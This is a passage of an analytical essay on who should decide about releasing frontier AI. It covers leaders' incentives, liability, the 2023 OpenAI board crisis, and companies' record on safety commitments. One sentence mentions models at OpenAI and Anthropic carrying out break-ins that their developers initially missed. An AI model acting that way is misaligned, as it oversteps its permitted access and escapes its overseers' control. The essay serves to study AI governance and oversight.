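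Jones himself calls the yearly risks in his model "completely made up". The model also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people would disagree. It leaves out the option of waiting, which matters a great deal for a release decision. Even someone who accepts the 29 per cent figure should delay releasing an AI model if another year of safety work would halve the danger with few drawbacks.

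Jones points out that the rich should be less willing than the poor to gamble their lives for higher consumption, which gives some support to people who trust leaders' incentives. A billionaire chief executive should therefore be more cautious than most of his customers, if he is motivated by consumption. But Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk*, wondered whether entrepreneurs might not be very risk averse. That seems plausible, since founding a company is a gamble that most people decline.

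The larger difficulty is that of two honest leaders who agree on every fact, one could accept a 2 per cent risk and the other 35 per cent. They would differ only in how much they value extra wealth or living to 200. Evidence about AI can't resolve that difference, so a chief executive who decides alone makes the value judgement for everyone else.

### When the most optimistic leader decides

Now suppose that every leader wants exactly what the public wants. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that harmful steps would still happen too often if each leader could act alone. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be safe, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

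1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five leaders each independently have a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. One error is enough to cause harm, even if the other four leaders decide correctly. In 1859, many landowners could have released wild rabbits in Australia. One of them, Thomas Austin, released some, thinking that a few could do little harm, and they became a plague.

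One objection is that AI leaders don't judge independently, because they read each other's research and hire each other's staff. Umoh reports that in September 2026 Altman suggested the leading companies were discussing collective action. If five leaders shared everything and reached a single judgement that was no better than one leader's, the chance of a mistake would fall from 41 per cent back to 10 per cent. If they kept their separate judgements but agreed that nobody would act without a majority, it would fall below 1 per cent.

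This reply is a good one, but it works best where leaders have agreed to be bound. Bostrom and colleagues treat sharing information as a first defence but doubt that it is enough, because people often still disagree after seeing the same facts. Sometimes the information is itself dangerous, as it would be if a company had found a new way to break into computers. Leaders who think alike can also make the same mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both initially missed break-ins by their own models.

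The paper also describes a remedy that doesn't require leaders to communicate with each other. Before acting, each leader should ask what he would believe if he were the only one who thought the step was a good idea. In one version of the model, where any of four people could act, each should do so only if he expects the step's benefits to exceed its harms by at least the typical size of his own errors. But the remedy requires the most humility from the most confident leader, and in a race he may see a rival's hesitation as an opportunity.

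Defenders of a concentrated path can cite this result, since a single developer with a 10 per cent error rate makes fewer mistakes than five such developers who each act alone. But requiring many outside checks carries a similar risk. If five agencies could each veto a release, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a good one, 41 per cent of good releases would be blocked. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. The mathematics supports deciding jointly, but it gives no reason to prefer companies over governments or governments over companies.

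### What a court can take

Zuckerberg's argument that liability will keep companies careful depends on their having enough to lose, rather than on anybody's humility. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when they don't. A company can't pay more than it has, so an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

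How much this weakens a company's caution depends on the legal rule. Suppose an AI company is worth $1.5 trillion and its model has a 1 per cent chance of doing $6 trillion of damage. A $10 billion safeguard would halve that chance. The public should want it, because it would prevent $30 billion of damage on average.

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. This company can lose only $1.5 trillion, so its expected loss is $15 billion without the safeguard and $7.5 billion with it. The safeguard costs $10 billion and saves the company only $7.5 billion, so the company doesn't buy it. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care pays nothing. The safeguard then saves the company the full $15 billion, so the company buys it. Shavell proved the general result that a negligence rule can make a company careful even when the possible harm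 exceeds its assets.

That favors Zuckerberg more than critics of self-regulation usually admit. But a negligence rule works only if a court can determine what proper care would have been. OpenAI had no fixed standard for Astra's safeguards, and a judge would have found it even harder to set one.

The frontier companies are also far richer than Shavell's electricity company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) uses damages of about $20 billion, which insurers could feasibly cover, as a practical test of whether an AI company could pay. Anthropic easily passes this test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand, and the company listed at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*. The threat of a lawsuit should therefore make the company's leaders more careful to prevent accidents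 that cost tens of billions and that victims can trace to a particular model.

Liability works less well for the largest disasters. Shareholders might lose the whole $1.5 trillion, but victims couldn't collect that much, because most of that value reflects expected future profits that a catastrophe would destroy. Some harms are also hard to trace to one company, which lowers the expected penalty further. After human extinction, no one would be left to sue. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) supports clearer liability for AI companies but concludes that law that acts after the harm can't prevent all of it, so regulation is also needed.

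Shavell considered several remedies and found a flaw in each. Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for the risk in advance, and makes it careful if the insurer can observe its precautions. If the insurer can't, the company may become less careful, since the insurer now pays for the harm. A minimum asset requirement keeps out small firms that could have operated safely. Safety regulation is limited by what the regulator knows. Criminal penalties can deter a manager whose company has little to lose, but they are expensive to impose. He suspected that a combination would work best, and each remedy needs somebody outside the company to run it.

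### What the leaders own

A lawsuit takes money from a company, and how much of that comes out of the chief executive's pocket depends on what he owns.

Before Anthropic listed, press reports put Amodei's stake at about 2 per cent, one of the smallest for any founder taking a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026) calculated from the prospectus, in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, that Amodei's 240.6 million shares came to only about 1.4 per cent. At the offer price of $83 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), they were worth about $20 billion, before subtracting any he sold in the offering.

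Altman has no equity in OpenAI apart from what he described to *Vanity Fair* as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he now considers it a mistake not to have taken stock.

Zuckerberg owned about 13 per cent of Meta in 2025. Elon Musk owned roughly two-fifths of SpaceX before it had an AI division, a share that has probably changed since, not least because the company sold $75 billion of stock when it listed in June 2026 (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* gives the figure). The differences are large:

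| Leader | Share of the company | Gain if its value rises by $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | No direct equity | Close to nothing |
| Amodei, Anthropic | About 1.4% | $1.4 billion |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | About 13% | $13 billion |
| Musk, SpaceX | Roughly 40%, if unchanged | $40 billion |

A chief executive with a smaller stake in the company bears less of the cost of caution. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $1 billion and lowers everyone's chance of dying by one in a thousand. American economists commonly value a life at $10 million, so the safeguard is worth $10,000 to each person, or more than $3 trillion across the United States. The company can't charge people for that benefit. A chief executive who owns 1.4 per cent bears $14 million of the cost, so he would need to value his own life at $14 billion to buy the safeguard for selfish reasons, which a very rich man might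 do. With a 13 per cent stake, he would need to value it at $130 billion. On this narrow test, Altman has the best incentives of the four because he bears almost none of the cost.

This gap between safety's value to everybody and its value to the buyer may explain another of Jones's results. In 2025 he calculated how much a country of purely selfish people should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8 per cent of national income, although in a third of them the best amount was zero. He concluded that the world is probably spending too little even by selfish standards, and asked how AI companies could be made to bear the risks they create for others.

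Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the gifts at about $79 billion at the last private price; they would be worth about $112 billion at the offer price. The prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, made a similar promise in 2015 covering 99 per cent of their Facebook shares.

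If Amodei keeps his pledge, he will have about $4 billion left at the offer price instead of $20 billion. The pledge is generous, but it probably changes his incentives less than it seems to. If extra wealth loses value as fast as it does in Jones's more cautious cases, the last $16 billion would have added little to Amodei's own comfort anyway. The gift also grows with the share price, so a founder who wants to pay for malaria treatment or help displaced workers has an unselfish reason to want Anthropic to be worth more. A delayed release could cost his causes money. The pledge is better evidence of his character than of his incentives, and it will be stronger evidence of character once he has given the money away.

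A chief executive who owns no shares in their company can still have a financial interest in what it does. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's extensive personal investments. In 2021 he put $375 million into Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from fusion, which stands to gain if AI companies need much more power. He was also a shareholder in Reddit when OpenAI agreed in 2024 to license its content. OpenAI said that its independent directors had approved the deal and that another executive had led it. Those steps are a sensible way to handle a single contract, but they can't remove a general financial interest in the industry growing quickly.

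In September Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, saying the company wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Investors and staff with shares had to wait for their money. Altman had hardly any shares to sell, so outsiders can learn less from his decision about what he would personally give up than they could have learned about Amodei from the same decision.

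### Power and fame

The *Vanity Fair* interviewer asked Altman whether he does the job for power. He answered candidly that this "would be closer to true" than money, and that he wanted to have the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark. His B in the private-risk model could therefore be large even though he owns almost none of OpenAI.

Fame may be a more dangerous motive than money. An investor who owns shares in every AI company doesn't much care which of them wins. A chief executive can't spread his chance at fame across companies in the same way, and the person who builds superintelligence second may get little credit for it. A leader who wants to be first therefore loses something when a careful rival succeeds, even if he and everyone else become richer and healthier. The desire for fame also may not fade as quickly with success as the desire for more possessions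 does with wealth.

Fame can also make people careful. Few want to be remembered for a catastrophe, and a leader who would barely notice a fine might dread that. But this works only when the public can tell who was responsible, and the public blames leaders for disasters much more reliably than it credits them for restraint. If a chief executive prevents an accident by holding back a model, most people never learn of it.

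Altman said that having no equity had turned out to be a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people don't think that way and can't make sense of it. He has a point, since outsiders can roughly calculate what a shareholder wants but have to guess at what drives someone who turned the shares down. A board can adjust the incentives of a leader who works for money, for example by making him wait ten years before he can sell his shares, but it has no such tool for someone who wants to be the person who decides. Anthropic has explicitly separated control from money. The special share that gives its founders their votes has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A leader who cares mainly about wealth might accept an outside regulator if the company stayed profitable, but a regulator takes away what a leader wants if he cares mainly about making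 the decision himself.

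## What OpenAI's history shows about judging and removing a leader

In September 2017 OpenAI's founders were trying to work out which of them wanted control for its own sake. OpenAI was still a small nonprofit, but its leaders had decided it needed billions of dollars for computing power and were negotiating the terms of a new for-profit company. Elon Musk, who had supplied much of the early money, wanted most of the shares and the job of chief executive. Sam Altman also wanted to be chief executive, and the other two founders in the negotiation, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, had to decide how far to trust each man.

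### The 2017 emails

On 20 September 2017, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". OpenAI published the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024).

Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want that. He proposed to start with four board seats to the others' three, and expected his influence to fall to about a quarter as the board grew to sixteen. They doubted him because of how he had negotiated. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the role. They feared that he would keep control as the company approached AGI, even if he didn't currently intend to.

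They were less sure what Altman wanted. They praised him for standing up to Musk, but wrote that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because "we don't understand your cost function" (roughly, what he was trying to achieve and what he would give up for it). His stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

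They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control, and that they had been afraid that speaking up would damage the relationship. So even among four close colleagues, money and fear had already got in the way of an honest assessment. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He left the board in February 2018, and Altman became chief executive the following year.

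OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so the selection probably makes him look worse than a complete record would. The doubts about Altman in the emails are more credible because OpenAI had nothing to gain from including them.

When Altman testified in that lawsuit in May 2026, he said the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). He recalled that the others had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk had suggested it might pass to his children.

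Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual. Six years later, the staff's threat to leave settled the dispute over who ran OpenAI in the chief executive's favour.

### What the directors knew

By autumn 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, were independent and held no equity in OpenAI. On paper the board was unusually well placed to dismiss a chief executive, since Altman had no shares to outvote it with. That June he had said it was important that the board could fire him.

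Some directors thought Altman told them too little. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the release happened without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she isn't a neutral witness. But Toner made the same complaint in a 2024 podcast interview, saying the directors learned of the launch from Twitter. Altman responded that he disagreed significantly with her recollection of events.

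When the founders were planning OpenAI in 2015, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. Few people would put the first ChatGPT in that category, but a board can't apply such a rule to launches it doesn't hear about.

The most serious accusations came from Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He described writing the memo in testimony for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He said he used a disappearing email because he worried about leaks, and didn't send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions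 "disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. According to one section, Altman misrepresented to her what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about an internal safety board's review of the model GPT-4 Turbo. Murati later testified, Futurism reported, that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had approved skipping certain safety steps. Altman told the court he did not accept the testimony portraying him as dishonest.

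Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever conceded that he had checked very little. He hadn't asked Kwon about the conversation, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had been for or against it. He hadn't spoken to several other people the memo named as witnesses because, he said, it didn't occur to him. He did not withdraw the accusations, but said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

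Murati may well have been right, and she later gave her own account under oath. But in November 2023 the directors had a long document that looked like many separate pieces of evidence and depended heavily on her. Secrecy made it hard for them to find other sources. A board that suspects its chief executive of manipulating information can investigate openly, which gives him a chance to interfere, or decide quickly and be unable to defend its decision. An outside investigator who could preserve documents and compel people to testify would have made that choice easier.

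The timing of Altman's removal depended mostly on who was on the board, and little on any new discovery. Sutskever had been considering the removal for at least a year, and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After several directors left for other reasons, there were enough votes to remove him.

### Dismissal and return

On Friday 17 November four directors dismissed Altman. *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023) said they did so because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had hindered its work, but it gave no example. The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman quit.

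Staff and investors had no way to tell whether the accusation was true. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI, announced that it would hire him and Brockman to lead a new AI group. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that by the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft had told the signatories it would have jobs for all of them.

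Employees also had a financial reason to want a quick settlement. They were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. The letter doesn't show how many people signed for the money, how many out of loyalty or anger at an unexplained decision, and how many because everyone around them had signed.

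The signatories also accused the directors of saying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Sutskever remembers Toner saying something like this to the executives. It was less absurd than it sounded, because the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's purpose, which could survive the company's failure. But the staff who were threatening to leave would have kept building AI under Altman at Microsoft, where OpenAI's board had no authority.

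A director could therefore distrust Altman and still want him back. Suppose she rates OpenAI under a better leader at 10, OpenAI under Altman at 4, and Altman at Microsoft with most of the staff at 1. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the staff will follow him, dismissing him scores 8.2 on average, compared with 4 for keeping him. If the chance rises to 90 per cent, dismissing him scores only 1.9, and she should reinstate him even though her opinion of him hasn't changed.

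At least two of the people behind the accusations seem to have reasoned this way. Sutskever signed the letter and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati, whose name came first on the letter, testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". So the fact that 97 per cent of the staff wanted Altman back doesn't mean that they all thought he was honest.

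That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, the other directors were more supportive, and he didn't know which side had suggested it. Practical obstacles ended the talks almost immediately. If the directors trusted Anthropic's leaders more than Altman, the merger might have looked like an improvement. But it would also have combined two of the leading AI companies on the judgement of a few people over a weekend.

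Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the board.

### What the review settled

The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI released a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the old board had acted within its powers but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond.

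That last finding doesn't show that the board was wrong to dismiss Altman, because a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct doesn't require it. WilmerHale also found that the old board had accurately stated its reasons in public, and Taylor told reporters that it had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But the summary contains no finding on whether Altman had misled the directors, which anyone deciding whether to trust him would want to know first.

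Trust and safety are also hard to separate. If Murati's account is correct, Altman misrepresented whether OpenAI could skip safety steps. That could alarm a director even if she didn't think the model in question was dangerous, because she would have to rely on Altman's word about the next one.

OpenAI did not publish the report itself. It had some reason not to, since witnesses speak more freely in confidence. But outsiders had to rely on the account of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review and had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed to assess the investigation.

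Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Altman conceded that he should have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care".

### What came out later

Two months after the review, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Chief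 executives sign plenty of documents they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove he lied. OpenAI dropped the provision and released former employees from their promises.

Regardless of who knew about them, these agreements distorted the evidence about OpenAI's leaders. Only former employees with complaints risked losing a lot of money by speaking, so outsiders would have heard too much praise. The new board judged Altman while the agreements were still in force.

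In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documents, news reports and statements by former staff about OpenAI's governance and Altman's conduct. Most of the material was already public, but collecting it made it easier to compare statements made years apart. The groups were making a case against OpenAI's leadership and had no duty to look for evidence in its favour.

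According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than 100 people over a year and a half for an investigation published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. They drew on memos that Sutskever and Dario Amodei had compiled at OpenAI, which they described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Altman responded in a blog post, and a month later he answered similar accusations in court.

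A hundred interviews are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent observations, because many of the accounts share sources. The directors relied on Sutskever, who relied on Murati, and reporters and lawyers later relied on all of them. Sutskever, Murati, Amodei and Musk have also founded their own AI companies, which could bias their accounts. But Amodei left OpenAI almost three years before the dismissal, so his complaints can't have come from Murati's screenshots. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and stood to lose money if he damaged it. He and Brockman had also written about Altman's shifting explanations in 2017, when they badly wanted to keep working with him. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that several close colleagues found Altman hard to believe, but weaker evidence that he told any particular lie.

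At the trial, Musk's lawyer began cross-examining Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The lawyer cited a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying" and asked whether Altman had misled people in business. DW reports that Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and, when pressed, said he did not think he had misled people. The lawyers also raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman holds a stake, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

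Jurors could learn little from those answers, because an honest man and a liar would both give them. They could learn more from the documents and sworn accounts that the lawsuit had forced into the open, some of which helped Altman. Much of the best evidence about his character became public only because a rich rival had sued him. Without the lawsuit, the public might never have heard Murati's account or found out how little Sutskever had checked.

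### Does private conduct predict misconduct?

A board might hope for more objective evidence than colleagues' complaints. In *Executives' 'Off-the-Job' Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014) ran background checks on top executives of American companies and compared those whose companies had misstated their accounts with executives at other companies. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published the full study in 2015.

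Chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record, for anything from domestic violence to a traffic violation, were more likely to commit accounting fraud themselves, but their companies were no more prone to honest errors or to fraud by other insiders. Chief executives who owned expensive cars, boats or houses were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but honest errors and fraud by other insiders were more common at their companies. These differences grew the longer the chief executive stayed, and the rising risk of fraud was associated with weaker monitoring by the board.

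The samples were small because background checks are expensive, and included only misreporting that regulators had caught. A later study using a different measure found a similar result. In *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (2019), John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana used leaked customer records from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. Companies whose chief executive or finance chief had used the site were more than twice as likely to have engaged in misconduct.

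Correlations like these are a poor basis for judging one person, because serious fraud is rare. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 chief executives, 20 commit fraud. Four of those 20 (a fifth) have a legal record, as do 49 of the 980 honest executives (a twentieth). A board that rejected everyone with a record would turn away 49 honest executives along with the four fraudsters, and would still accept the other 16 fraudsters.

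The finding about tenure is more useful because, if standards slip over the years as a board gets used to its chief executive, a careful choice at the start isn't enough and somebody has to keep checking. None of this research measured whether executives make good decisions about rare disasters, which is a different skill from keeping honest accounts.

### The altruist whom investors believed

Sam Bankman-Fried would have passed most informal tests of character. He said he was making money to give it away, in line with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He drove a Toyota Corolla, though Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, later testified that he chose it because it was better for his image. In November 2022 his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A year later a jury convicted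 him of fraud and conspiracy, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Experienced investors backed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, examined FTX for about eight months before investing. It later wrote off $275 million and said its belief in Bankman-Fried's "actions, judgment and leadership" appeared to have been misplaced. The venture capital firm Sequoia wrote off more than $210 million.

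*Time* reported in 2023 that several of Sam Bankman-Fried's early colleagues had left his trading firm in 2018 and warned leaders of the effective altruism movement that he was dishonest. At the time, those leaders could easily have taken this for a quarrel among young colleagues at a start-up. Close colleagues were also the first to complain about Sam Altman at OpenAI, and people further away also found the complaints hard to judge. However, none of the accusations against Altman is anything like the theft of customers' money.

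A leader's altruism can be dangerous even when it is sincere. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried said he would flip a coin if one side destroyed the world, as long as the other made it more than twice as good. In the model of private risk, someone with those preferences accepts a chance of disaster above 50 per cent. Even someone who knew that his concern for humanity was real would have had a good reason to keep him away from the decision.

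### The leader, the board or the structure

Toner and McCauley put much of the blame for the events of 2023 on Altman. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, takes a similar view. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he asks whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack.

Altman's defenders can interpret the same facts differently. A small group of directors acted on evidence they hadn't checked, gave no example of what he had done wrong, and came close to losing most of the company's staff. Sutskever himself now says the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Almost the entire staff wanted Altman back, and a new board supported him after a long review. On this reading, the case shows that people who check a leader can be less reliable than the leader, which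 is a fair warning against assuming that more oversight always leads to better decisions.

Others blame OpenAI's structure. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* traced much of the conflict to a nonprofit board's control of a big, fast-growing business. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor, and Microsoft could offer the staff jobs. Better evidence and a fuller explanation might have won over some of the 747 employees, but the staff would still have had Microsoft's offer and an interest in the share sale.

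These explanations are more compatible than they seem. The board's mistakes are the best documented, because both Sutskever and WilmerHale described them. Altman's lack of candour is disputed, but several people who worked closely with him have described it under oath. The structure would have made removal hard even with a much better board and a much worse leader. A defender of trusted leadership can use the board's mistakes to argue against outside checks, but the other two explanations count against relying on insiders.

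OpenAI's history casts the most doubt on the idea that people can know a leader's character before they have to depend on it. Directors who regularly met with Altman disagreed about him with his staff and with the directors who replaced them, and nine years of emails, memos, interviews and testimony have not settled the disagreement. Sutskever now doubts that a good enough person can be found. He testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be very good at handling power, that it is "very hard" for a saint to get into that position, and that the choice will be like choosing between politicians.

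Popper's approach is to limit the damage a bad ruler can do, so it doesn't depend on finding an exceptionally virtuous one. An inspector with access to OpenAI's records in 2023 could have found out whether GPT-4 Turbo went through its safety review, and ordered one if it hadn't. The inspector could have done this without knowing whether Altman had lied to Murati about the review.

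## Do leaders keep safety promises when they become costly?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that had four years to work out how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Outsiders may never know whether Altman is honest, but they can compare what he and other leaders promised with what their companies did, and they learn most from promises that were expensive to keep.

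### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

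The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Anthropic second with 80, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13.

Companies did best on promises that took little to keep. All sixteen described what their models can do, which also promotes the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk on the list, or that they shared non-public information with the government. Ten or eleven companies (the paper's text and results table differ on Palantir) scored zero on protecting model weights, which requires expensive security.

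A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores the same as one that leaves them exposed. The scoring could also be generous. Companies that make no audio or images received full marks for watermarking them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Nobody knows how much of what the companies did they would have done without the promises.

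### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and six had not. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases like "we may consider".

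Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent. The scores are low partly because the industry is young, whereas aviation had decades to develop its practices. But a company that copied the best existing provision on each point from its rivals would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could promise much more without inventing anything. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Without a clear definition, it is hard to show later that a company accepted too much.

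Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents rather than their behaviour, and they point out that a company can act better or worse than its documents suggest. xAI, now part of SpaceX, released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the test results it had committed to share. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, which xAI published that August, did not include the thresholds. SaferAI also has an interest in one of the grades, since it helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that ranked third.

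The newest assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), is meant to cover companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The panel's highest grade for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI, was a D+.

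| Company | White House promises with public evidence, 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Rank in the Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 1st of 9 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2nd |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 3rd |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 4th |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 7th |

The percentages fall sharply between the first two columns because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step towards a vague promise, whereas Stelling and colleagues compared each framework with what a nuclear operator would have to write. The order of the companies is more informative than their scores, and it is fairly stable.

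The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and at least two of its seven reviewers lead campaigning groups. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. But anyone can check the Index's most important finding by reading the companies' documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The same four companies once banned military uses of their models and have since sought defence work, though Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's terms at considerable cost.

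### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Anthropic made the best known of these promises in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger.

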